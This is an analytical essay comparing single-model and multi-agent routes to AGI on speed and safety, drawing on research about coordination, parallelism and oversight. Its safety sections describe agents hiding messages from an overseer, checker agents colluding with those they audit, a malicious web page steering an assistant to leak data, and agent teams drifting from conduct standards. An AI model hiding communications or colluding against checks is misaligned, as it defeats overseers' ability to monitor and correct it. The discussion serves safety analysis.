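# Speed and safety in the choice between a single AGI and a multi-agent path to advanced AI

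## What the two routes are, and what "faster" and "safer" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do any cognitive task that people routinely do. Most writing about AGI describes a single-model, or monolithic, route, in which a developer trains better models until one is capable enough by itself. On the multi-agent route, general ability first appears in a group of AI systems that divide work, communicate, and check or trade with one another, so the group can do what no member can do alone. Developers and governments can support either route with money and rules, so it matters which is faster, which is safer, and whether the same route is both.

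A model is a trained network, and a developer can run many copies of it at once. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, with some autonomy and tools such as a web browser. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues define the word more broadly in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, to include humans. They focus on multi-agent systems whose parts have partly independent goals, abilities or permissions, and whose overall behaviour depends on how the parts coordinate. Alignment is how far a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, including any ethical limits they have stated.

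The idea that general intelligence might not need a general agent is some years older than today's AI agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS), a growing set of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translation or engineering design. One of the services is developing new services. He summarized the idea on a slide for a January 2019 workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considered a different kind of group, whose members are each already generally intelligent and may start out as identical copies. In December 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, gave the multi-agent route its current name, "patchwork AGI". The term means general intelligence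 that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI.

Drexler's services and the DeepMind patchwork are ways of reaching AGI. Ngo's collective mostly begins where the single-model route ends, because its members are already AGIs. He expected developers to copy even a lone AGI many times to get more work out of it, and to let the copies communicate. The choice of route therefore concerns how AGI is first developed, not how many AGIs exist afterwards. Ngo also thought it fairly likely that developers would train AGI among other agents. If that training produces a model that can do everything by itself, the developers have still taken the single-model route.

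### From one model to a market of agents

A range of arrangements lies between the two pure cases. In the simplest, one copy of one model carries out a task from start to finish. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this as the baseline in an experiment on AI consultancies. A single agent received a client's request, for instance from a regional bank that wanted a larger market and higher profit margins, and wrote the whole proposal. The researchers told it to simulate a discussion among consultants before writing, but the discussion still took place within one model.

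The next arrangement is one model with temporary helpers. Tomašev and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a financial report. A coordinating agent sends one helper to search for market news and company filings, a second to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a third to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary itself. No agent in the example could have produced the report alone, and Tomašev and colleagues present it as a small-scale patchwork. But if the coordinator is very capable and the helpers are little more than tools, the arrangement is close to the single-model end. Hyland and colleagues likewise warn designers that a system that needs a fully general coordinator, with access to all information and every tool, recreates the monolith one level up.

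A team of copies is many instances of one model working together under one developer. The press often calls it a swarm. The largest example so far is in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which describes about 10,000 agents running at once on a single unreleased model to work on an open problem in mathematics.

In a mixed ecosystem, the agents run on different models and answer to different owners. Suppose the coordinator in the financial report example has no document reader of its own, so it finds one that another company operates on another model and pays it for each filing. Arrangements like this need common standards for communication. Tomašev and colleagues point to two existing standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, through which a patchwork could form. The patchwork could also include people. If the agents set the objectives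 and hire humans only for narrow jobs, the authors would still count the whole as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

The line between one AI and many is less clear than these labels suggest. Donald Hobson, in a comment under Ngo's essay, doubted that it corresponds to anything real and suggested tests that would sharpen it, including whether two sets of computers would both go on pursuing something if every cable between them were cut, and whether the parts have different final goals, so that game theory applies to their dealings. A team of copies easily counts as many by the first test but may well not by the second, while a mixed ecosystem would usually count as many by both. An argument about strangers trading in a market may therefore not apply to 10,000 copies of one model, even though both are called "multi-agent".

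### Agents, developers and powers

The choice of route is a separate question from how many companies or states build advanced AI, and from whether one power ends up dominant, though people often confuse the three. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked inside one company, and ten rival laboratories could each build a single model that works alone.

The number of developers is a separate question with its own literature. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a centralised western project with several competing ones. The researchers, who call the piece a rough note, find it very unclear which would be better but lean against centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power. Their reasoning applies in much the same way whether each project builds one large model or a society of agents.

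Nor does the number of developers fix the number of powers. Forethought notes that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, which would spread its benefits, and that power might concentrate considerably even with several projects. (The researchers do not put great trust in the first possibility, since a lone project could go back on such arrangements more easily than a company that has competitors.)

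Mixing up these counts leads to wrong conclusions about speed. Pooling all western computing power in one project might bring AGI sooner, but the project's bureaucracy might delay it. Both effects come from merging developers, and the merged project could use that computing power to run either one giant model or a million small agents, so neither effect counts for or against the single-model route. The counts are linked only in the mixed ecosystem, which by definition has more than one owner.

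### What "faster" means

Arrival time is the calendar date at which a route first yields AGI. This sense of "faster" matters to anyone worried about how long society has to prepare. For a single model, we can at least imagine that date as the day it passes a broad set of tests. A patchwork of agents may have no such day, so observers might disagree even afterward about which route came first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. They think patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better method of coordination. They also tie its pace to how cheaply and easily businesses can put agents to work.

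Task time is the clock time a system needs to finish a given task. OpenAI reports that the agents in the mathematics run reached their result about 88 hours after it launched the first of them. That is a remarkably short task time, but we can infer little from it about arrival time, because the 88 hours leave out everything that went into making the model, which OpenAI considered far stronger than its predecessors. Task time could affect arrival time if the task is AI research itself, because teams of agents that do this research quickly could bring forward the date of AGI. Drexler built much of his case on automating this work.

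Cost is the money or computation needed to get a result. OpenAI executives put the cost of the mathematics run in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If a thousand agents beat one agent, the reason may be only that they used a thousand times the computation. Testing whether the teamwork added anything requires an equal-budget comparison, in which the team and the single agent get the same total computation or money. A developer with a deadline and ample money may still prefer the expensive team. But a route that needs huge spending on every task is unlikely to produce widespread general ability early, so cost also affects arrival time.

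### What "safer" means

In the comments on Ngo's essay, Wei Dai asked whether "safer" meant a better chance of eventually reaching some good outcome or a smaller chance of immediate catastrophe. Ngo replied that the main arguments for danger depend on certain properties, such as agency, unbounded goals and opacity to inspection, so a system with less of these is safer. Dai disagreed because he thought that most kinds of AGI would probably be unsafe and that perhaps only a few specific designs would lead to a good outcome, in which case a somewhat less agentic design might not be an improvement. Ngo conceded that safety might not rise steadily as the dangerous properties shrink, or might rise only past some threshold, but he did not think anyone understood the properties well enough to say.

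That dispute is still open, and a general verdict of "safer" inherits it. It helps to ask about narrower things that somebody could check.

The first is the alignment of each agent, meaning whether it keeps to its intended limits when tested alone. Most current safety methods address this because their designers had a single powerful system in mind.

Agents that behave well individually do not necessarily keep one another honest in a group. Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents pursued business goals more effectively than a single agent built on the same model, but followed the developer's published standards of conduct less closely. Groups of copies also risk correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, training or data. However, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one base model may be less likely to work at cross purposes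 than unrelated agents.

Safety also depends on noticing danger in time. A developer can test a single model before release, but a patchwork that forms by itself in a network might go unrecognised for a while. Agents that have to send messages at least give overseers something to read, though Ngo, who raised this hope, then qualified it.

Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the system and correct it. One company can switch off its own model, or its own team of copies, if the agents have not escaped its control. A mixed ecosystem has no single operator, and responsibility for a bad result may be hard to trace when many parties are involved. Hyland and colleagues still see an advantage in separate parts, because if investigators can identify the component at fault, they can repair or remove it without shutting down the whole system.

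An arrangement can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A team of copies under one owner may be easy to halt but prone to correlated failure, while a mixed ecosystem may have more varied weaknesses but nobody able to halt it. The claim that "multi-agent AI is safer" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which arrangement and which kind of safety it refers to.

### The four possible answers

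Either route could be faster, and either could be safer, so there are four possible cases. In two of them, the same route is both faster and safer, and a developer has no reason to hesitate. In the other two, the faster route is more dangerous, so the developer faces a trade-off. Choosing the safer route then means accepting a safety cost (also called the alignment tax), which is the time, money or capability given up to make a system safe.

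Three of the works above fit the table, but only loosely, because none of them measured when AGI would arrive. Drexler argued that services were both the shorter and the safer path, but he compared them with an agent that rewrites itself, which is not quite the same as a very large model. Hyland and colleagues accept less general capability per unit of computation in exchange for systems that people can restrict and verify. The teams that Shen and colleagues tested were more effective but less aligned, which is the opposite trade-off if effectiveness at business tasks can stand in for speed. The remaining cell fits anyone who expects a single model to reach AGI first and would rather test one system than supervise many.

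| | Single-model route is safer | Multi-agent route is safer |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-model route is faster** | No trade-off: build the single model | Real trade-off: accept delay or lower capability for a safer group of agents (Hyland and colleagues) |
| **Multi-agent route is faster** | Real trade-off: give up the team's speed for a safer single model (Shen and colleagues, by analogy) | No trade-off: build the group of agents (Drexler) |

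## Theoretical arguments about which route is faster

Neither route has produced AGI, so arguments about which is faster draw on economics, the history of machine learning and the mathematics of dividing up work. Some concern how soon AGI would arrive, while others concern only how quickly a system completes a task. Much of the disagreement comes from treating a gain in one as a gain in the other.

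### The economic case for many cheaper agents

Tomašev and colleagues base their economic case for a patchwork of agents on scarcity and dispersed knowledge. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, cost too much for most business tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. This demand supports a large population of specialised agents, and progress then consists mostly of getting better at sending each task to the right agent. They describe AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work.

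Much of the knowledge that keeps a firm running is in private records or in the habits of its staff. An agent working inside the firm can use those records, while an outside developer cannot train a model on them unless the firm shares them. Agents can also specialise through their scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its tools and sets the order of its steps. Scaffolding written for one field tends to make an agent better in that field and may make it worse in others, so agents built for different fields can end up with complementary skills.

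In the financial-report example, the coordinator has another agent read the company filings, which might save money if that agent runs on a cheaper model. *GPT-5.6 The System Card* lists the strongest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Sol, at $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $30 per million written, and the cheapest, Luna, at $1 and $6. If the filings ran to 10 million tokens and the extracted figures to 1 million, the extraction would cost $80 with Sol and $16 with Luna. Using Luna for the extraction and Sol for the analysis and summary would therefore save $64.

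However, saving money does not give a network new abilities. If Sol could have read the filings itself, the network produced the same report for less money and is no nearer to AGI than Sol was. The price of frontier models affects when AGI arrives only if cheap agents become so numerous and well connected that some combination of them can do things no single model can. Tomašev and colleagues assume this in their example, where none of the four agents could do the whole job. How often it is true of real networks depends on how uneven individual models' abilities remain. A network has less to add when its best member can do more alone, and some of the gaps in individual models are closing. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026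 its agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, though this is a different measure.

People who expect groups of agents to develop new collective abilities often point to human society, which solves problems that no individual could. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) calls this argument hollow, because groups of people also show collective stupidity. A patchwork AGI is still possible under this objection, but connecting agents is not enough to create one. Somebody also has to find a way to organise them that makes the group more able than its members.

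To save the $64, the coordinator's owner also has to pay for finding the cheaper reader, connecting to it, giving it access to the filings and checking that it has not misread a company's revenue. If this costs $100 a report, the owner will let Sol do the reading. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while these transaction costs are high. They also cite the "productivity J-curve" from the spread of electricity and information technology, in which firms first spent money on reorganising themselves and measured productivity fell before it rose.

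This is why Tomašev and colleagues give so much weight to shared protocols. Linking every pair of 1,000 agents separately would take 499,500 custom connections, whereas each agent would need to adopt a common standard only once. They think the network could become complex very quickly with transaction costs close to zero.

The economic case therefore concerns when a patchwork AGI would arrive, which depends as much on adoption as on invention. All its parts might exist for years before enough firms had connected them.

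### The case for one better model

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of the problem. A hand-designed team of agents seems to belong to the second group. Whoever designs the financial-report team, for example, decides in advance that reading and analysis are separate jobs. If an odd trend in the figures should send the analyst back to a footnote in the filing, the design may not allow it, whereas a model trained on the whole job could learn to go back.

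Dividing the work among agents can also lose information. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* reports the researchers' explanation that each handoff between agents risks losing relevant information, while a single agent keeps everything in one continuous chain of reasoning. For example, a detail may be lost when one agent summarises a filing for another. *Questions about the Future of AI* raises the same concern, along with the question of how large the penalty will be. A single agent may also lose the detail if the filing no longer fits in the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, a limit that Tomašev and colleagues expect a network to get around.

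In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that an AI that chooses its own actions would outperform one that only advises people, partly because it can learn which data to collect and how to use its computation. If he is right, competition would push developers to turn the bounded services in Drexler's version of the multi-agent route into more autonomous systems. But his argument does not imply that there would be only one agent at the end.

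Sutton's lesson has a similar limit, because it counts against teams whose structure people have designed but much less clearly against teams in general. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that even Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, thought the field had relied on strategies that needed too much handholding and would not scale naturally. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. The training was difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The newer agents work out their own structure for each task, which is close to what Sutton recommended, although the result is still a team.

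A sturdier argument for the single model is that improvements to it spread. When a developer releases a better model, the owner of any agent built on the old one can switch, and every agent in the network improves. A cleverer way of organising agents helps only the teams that use it. Brown gives the model most of the credit even for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, and less than a tenth to the use of many agents. Better models also erode the price advantage of specialists. OpenAI described Terra, the middle version of GPT-5.6, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. (Tomašev and colleagues foresaw cheaper frontier models and replied that a custom model might still be slightly cheaper, which is a thin margin on which to build an economy.)

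The spread of improvements also favors the multi-agent path, because a network can include the best single model of the day and so should rarely be less capable than that model for long. Which route reaches AGI first depends on how much the teamwork adds and how long the network takes to build. Suppose teamwork adds as much ability as eight months of progress in models. A network that takes three months to connect would reach AGI five months before the single model, while one that takes a year would arrive four months after it, when the single model had already made the teamwork unnecessary.

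### Teams that help to build the next model

The comparison so far treats the rate of progress in models as fixed, but teams of agents may change it. Understanding AI points out that when a team runs experiments on how to improve AI, the next model becomes more intelligent even though the team itself does not. Finishing this kind of work faster can therefore also bring advanced AI sooner.

AI is already automating some AI research. OpenAI says its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks was 46% in October 2026, twice the figure for March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says that humans remain central. Brown does not expect a hundredfold speed-up in AI research soon, though he has not ruled out a threefold one. Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the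 main methods of training models on human feedback, expects more. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he predicts much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research.

If that is right, the single-model route could reach AGI first even if teams of agents were very useful, because the teams would have built the model. A better model would also strengthen every network that uses it, so faster research would bring forward AGI by either route without settling which comes first. It would help teams of copies working inside a developer more than mixed ecosystems, because the copies can use a new model before its release, while agents in a mixed ecosystem have to wait until their owners can buy it.

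Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the usual inference that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence across every domain. He argues that automating research and development is not sufficient. The idea of dispersed knowledge lends his view some support. If an AI needs to know how hospitals, factories and law firms work, and that knowledge is scattered among them, then faster experiments in a laboratory will not supply it, and progress will also depend on adoption, which is slow.

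### The arithmetic of working in parallel

How much teams can speed up research depends on how well the work divides. Some work divides easily. Many research agents now fetch and examine several web pages at once, as *Agents running in parallel get there faster* describes, and in the financial-report example a hundred readers could each take one filing. But the coordinator cannot write the summary until the figures arrive, and adding readers does not make the writing faster.

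Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes the effect. If N agents can share a fraction p of a job equally, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If one agent needs 100 minutes for the report, 90 for reading and 10 for writing, then p, the share of the work that can be divided, is 0.9. With 100 readers, the reading takes 0.9 minutes and the whole job takes 10.9, which is about 9 times as fast. With 10,000 readers, the job still takes slightly more than 10 minutes. No number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast unless p rises. *Amdahl's Corollary, For Teams* applies Amdahl's law to groups of people and suggests that they can raise p by explaining and reviewing work, which makes more of it divisible later. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the speedup from 100 agents rises from about 9 times to about 50.

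Amdahl's law leaves out the losses that occur when agents repeat one another's work or stop to coordinate. Economists often model these losses by assuming that N researchers working together advance N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is the parallelisation exponent, or "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ = 1, there are no such losses. According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol and thinks that this matches economists' estimates for human teams. With 100 agents, research would go 10 times as fast as with one agent at λ = 0.5, about 16 times as fast at 0.6, and about 25 times as fast at 0.7.

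The exponent also determines how many more agent-hours a team uses than a single agent. If 100 agents finish in a tenth of the time one agent would need, they use ten times as many agent-hours. At λ = 0.7, they use about four times as many. A developer that wants AGI sooner may accept the extra agent-hours, but they put the team at a disadvantage in an equal-budget comparison.

Ord's estimate describes an early stage of the technology. Understanding AI expects that λ may rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate. It also notes that AI research consists largely of long tasks on which agents can check their progress, and that such tasks seem to suit teams. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives further reasons for optimism. New copies can start with the same knowledge, share code and experiment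 logs without years of training, and presumably will not leave to found a competitor. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr. That favours mixed teams for now, although he expects that developers will eventually be able to make copies more varied than human colleagues.

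### What models of an intelligence explosion assume

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI at an ever faster pace. Ord sets out the usual mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for technology in general:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, δ is the productivity of each, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For AI research, modellers often let A stand for the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power C multiplied by A, and putting C·A in place of L gives

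Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, progress in this model speeds up without limit if the exponent on A is more than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. This means extra researchers must add to progress faster than new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, for example, β must be below 0.6. Assuming a higher λ makes this condition much easier to meet.

Some models assume higher values of λ. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares these assumptions with the evidence and doubts that large teams will bring dramatic increases in capability. Naam describes an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to λ = 1. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast if the level of software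 stays the same. That implies an exponent of about 1.4, because 2^1.4 is roughly 2.6. An exponent above 1 means that extra researchers help one another more than they get in the way, which the equation as Ord presents it does not allow.

The assumptions lead to very different speeds, relative to one agent:

| Assumption | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, p = 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
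| λ = 0.5 (low end of Ord's range) | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| λ = 0.7 (high end of Ord's range) | 5 | 25 | 630 |
| λ = 1 (Eth and Davidson) | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Doubling labour gives 2.6 times the progress (Chan and colleagues) | 24 | 570 | 330,000 |

The last row is a rough conversion, because Chan and colleagues count "effective" research labour, which is not quite the same as the number of agents.

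Every row except the first keeps rising as the number of agents grows. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research faces similar obstacles. Training runs include computations that must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and combine their results.

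Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as a good simulator or better software for coordinating agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits progress. If the technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not claim to know which case applies, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

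Ord's own contribution is to account for the time each turn of the feedback loop takes. If designing, training and testing a new model takes four months, a team of any size can produce only three generations a year. He shows that capability cannot grow towards infinity at a finite date unless this period shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and AGI could arrive sooner even without a runaway process. A threefold speed-up would turn three years of research into one. Under Amdahl's law, that is possible if agents can share two thirds of the work, though only with a very large number of them.

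### Speed without intelligence

Naam accepts that more agents save time, but argues that they add little to the difficulty of the problems a team can solve, which is what he means by intelligence. He ranks the possible returns from adding agents. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. Below them are returns that shrink with every tenfold increase or stop altogether. Naam places the clearest evidence from larger teams at the bottom of this ranking.

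Logarithmic returns would be too weak to sustain an explosion. Each time AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, but under logarithmic returns this adds only a constant amount to their output. If the research needed for each doubling grows by a fixed percentage, it eventually outgrows that output, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Naam also points to OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. Fitting a power law to these figures gives an exponent of about 0.1. The comparison is crude because a shortage of chips for experiments could produce the same result even if the agents worked together perfectly.

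Where a team's returns fall on the ladder depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord makes the underlying point about chess. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a measure of strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is also multiplying its odds of beating a fixed opponent. By the same reasoning, a team whose rating rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents would show logarithmic returns in rating and a power law in odds. Ord's λ concerns the rate of research, and Naam's curves concern the difficulty of problems, so both could be right. A plateau is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because a team that has stopped improving shows no gains on any scale.

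Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, was not sure how much the objection matters while the underlying models are still improving at a steady and impressive rate. His reply is reasonable if the question is when AGI will arrive, but it also attributes most of the progress to the single model. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers another reply, that diminishing returns may hold only within the current way of building AI, and that capable systems could discover new approaches. It predicts something like this in the coming decade, with researchers and agents working together at first.

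Naam thinks self-sustaining progress will need conceptual breakthroughs of that kind, and he doubts that even millions of copies of today's models would keep making them. He also says that he would like more experimental data and that the returns may change. Trammell proposes a test that could help, in which researchers would give increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and measure progress over a fixed period. They could then see how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly repeat the others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

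## Theoretical arguments about which route is safer

A group of weak agents may look safer than one powerful AGI simply because less capable systems can do less harm. Ngo controls for this by comparing a collective of AGIs with a single AGI that could do as much intellectual work as the whole collective, particularly high-level work such as scientific research and strategic decisions. Hyland and colleagues instead count limited ability among the attractions of a group. Some of the disagreement about safety comes from this difference.

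### One AGI against a collective of equal ability

Ngo compared a single AGI with a collective of AIs on four properties, starting with how easily people could interpret them. The members of a collective have to communicate in some shared language, which overseers might be able to read, whereas the modules inside a single AGI may develop specialised ways of communicating. Human speech carries far less information than human thought, but AIs could exchange data at any rate their designers allow. Ngo therefore suggested limiting the rate at which members of a collective can exchange data.

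Donald Hobson pointed out in the comments that limiting the length of agents' messages could backfire. If agents could send only one bit, they would send whatever mattered most, and overseers would learn what that was. But a tight limit also gives agents a reason to compress their messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it. Overseers would probably do better to require plain language than short messages.

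Agents can also hide messages in plain language. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another could recover it, while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, with no special training in the task. These are old models, but success rose with ability, and it rose further when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Agents that had worked together on a long task would share a lot of such knowledge. Hyland and colleagues accept that a group's overall behaviour may be hard to predict, but reply that the inner workings of one large model are also very hard to translate into human concepts. They think a group could be easier to govern even if its mechanics were less transparent, provided that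 somebody confines the agents to legible channels and monitors them.

Ngo expected a collective to be able to rewrite its own norms for working together. He thought a single AGI's modules would fit together more rigidly, because one training process shaped them jointly. Joint training also makes the modules more efficient, which is why he thought a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two people collaborating. Hobson saw no evidence that an AGI's internal structure must be hard to modify, since many obstacles to altering a brain do not apply to software. Flexibility can help or harm safety, because overseers can change a group's rules, but so can the agents, perhaps after the overseers have finished testing.

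Ease of retraining favours the single AGI, because its developer can train it on a new objective in the same way as on the old one. The developer of a collective may not know which member caused a good or bad result. Ngo gave the example of an agent that gets in the others' way while it learns a useful skill. The group's reward falls, so the agent learns to stop trying. A developer with a team of copies could apply the same correction to every copy, but would still have to work out which correction improves the team.

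Ngo found agency, the tendency to pursue goals, tricky to compare between a collective and a single AGI. If its members have different goals, a collective may be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AGI. But competition among the members could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour that none of them would choose alone. He concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the individual members, and found it much less clear which type to prefer for a given training method.

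Wei Dai's main objection, apart from his question about what "safer" meant, concerned the burden of proof. He thought making anything smarter than humans was dangerous unless its makers knew exactly what they were doing, including socially and politically. Ngo replied that people who claim the world could end in a particular way should carry the burden, and that most of the mechanisms on Dai's list had not received even one critical blog post. Dai compared this to someone before the nuclear age accepting only the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because no one had worked out the other dangers in detail. They also drew opposite lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic, then a few months old. Dai saw a poor response to an obvious threat, while Ngo was encouraged that some countries had coped well and that democracies had been willing to lock down at all.

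Dai and Ngo also disagreed about whether a varied collective would last. Dai had argued elsewhere that AGI would greatly increase economies of scale by reducing coordination costs, which would favour very large groups of AGIs with the same aims. Ngo expected differences in intelligence to matter more than differences in coordination costs. He added that people would hesitate to hand all their resources to one AGI without knowing whether it was aligned, and that making every AGI obey the same person would effectively make that person a dictator.

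### Narrow parts and what they add up to

Drexler proposes building AI services instead of an AGI, which avoids the question of what goals an AGI would have. A translation service, for example, needs no goal that persists after it has translated a document.

Computer security offers a working example of limiting what each part of a system can do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post inviting proposals for the Foresight Institute to fund, points to seL4, a small operating-system core whose components can reach a region of memory or another component only if the designer has explicitly permitted it. Engineers have proved its isolation properties mathematically, and autonomous vehicles running on it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. Hyland and colleagues apply the idea to an office assistant, arguing that no single agent should have private data, untrusted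 web pages and an unrestricted channel to the outside world, because a malicious page could then instruct it to send the data out. Splitting these powers among three agents removes the easiest attack, even if all three run on the same model.

Competition could undo this safety by pushing services towards autonomy, as Branwen's argument about tool AIs implies. Hammond and colleagues likewise expect systems that wait for a human to be at a disadvantage. If one firm's purchasing service waits for approval while a rival's agent buys immediately, the rival gets the stock. The Foresight post replies that it might not matter whether specialised AI scientists eventually become agents, as long as people embed them early in a system of checks and balances. This reply concedes a lot, because safety would then depend on the checks rather than on the narrowness of the services.

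Narrow systems can also be dangerous in combination. Hammond and colleagues describe one system that plans experiments, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals. Together they could design dangerous new compounds in a loop, though none could do so alone. This weakens the argument for narrowness most when the group has to match an AGI's abilities, because the group then has whatever dangerous abilities the AGI would have had. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group might acquire goals that none of its members has. They admit that this is speculative, and it is the only one of their risk factors for which they offer no case study.

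Hyland and colleagues concede that nobody can cleanly separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. They would instead separate planning from execution and proposal from approval, so that the chemistry agents could design a compound but not order the ingredients. This seems right for many tasks, but it depends on the approving agent being able and inclined to refuse.

### Why checks can fail together

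Suppose three agents check a piece of work, and each misses 10% of its faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given fault 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so 10 of every 10,000 faults get through. If the agents are identical and see the same information, they all miss the same faults, and 1,000 get through, as many as with one agent.

Real checkers would fall somewhere in between. In the table, each checker still misses 10% of faults by itself, but some faults are invisible to all the checkers, and their other mistakes are independent.

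| Faults invisible to every checker | Missed by three checkers | Missed by ten checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent checkers) | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% (identical checkers) | 10% | 10% |

As checkers are added, even a small shared blind spot soon accounts for most of the faults they miss. If no checker can detect 1% of faults, three checkers let through about eleven times as many as independent ones would, and adding more can't bring the share missed below 1%. Money is then better spent on making the checkers different than on adding more of them.

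A team of copies is vulnerable to this, but a mixed ecosystem may not be much better. Hammond and colleagues note that only well-funded organisations can make the most advanced models, so a few similar models are likely to power most agents. Rival developers also train their models on much of the same data. This similarity also helps attacks spread. In one study they cite, a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their ordinary exchanges, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If every compromised agent passes the image to one new agent per round, it reaches a million agents in about 20 rounds.

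Checks also fail when the checker cooperates with the agent it is checking. Many proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on one system to oversee or attack another, and Hammond and colleagues note that collusion undermines them. Copies of the same system might collude without communicating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent facing its own copy might expect the copy to make the same choice, and so cooperate. Developers would welcome this cooperation when two agents write software together, but not when one agent audits the other's code.

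Drexler has argued that people can prevent collusion among AI agents fairly easily by restricting the agents' communication and varying their design, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few researchers have studied how well the proposed safety schemes resist collusion. Drexler's remedy would also presumably slow shared work, because the agents would differ more and communicate less.

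### How well-behaved agents fail as a group

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three types, according to what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though cooperation would have left them all better off. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways people do not want.

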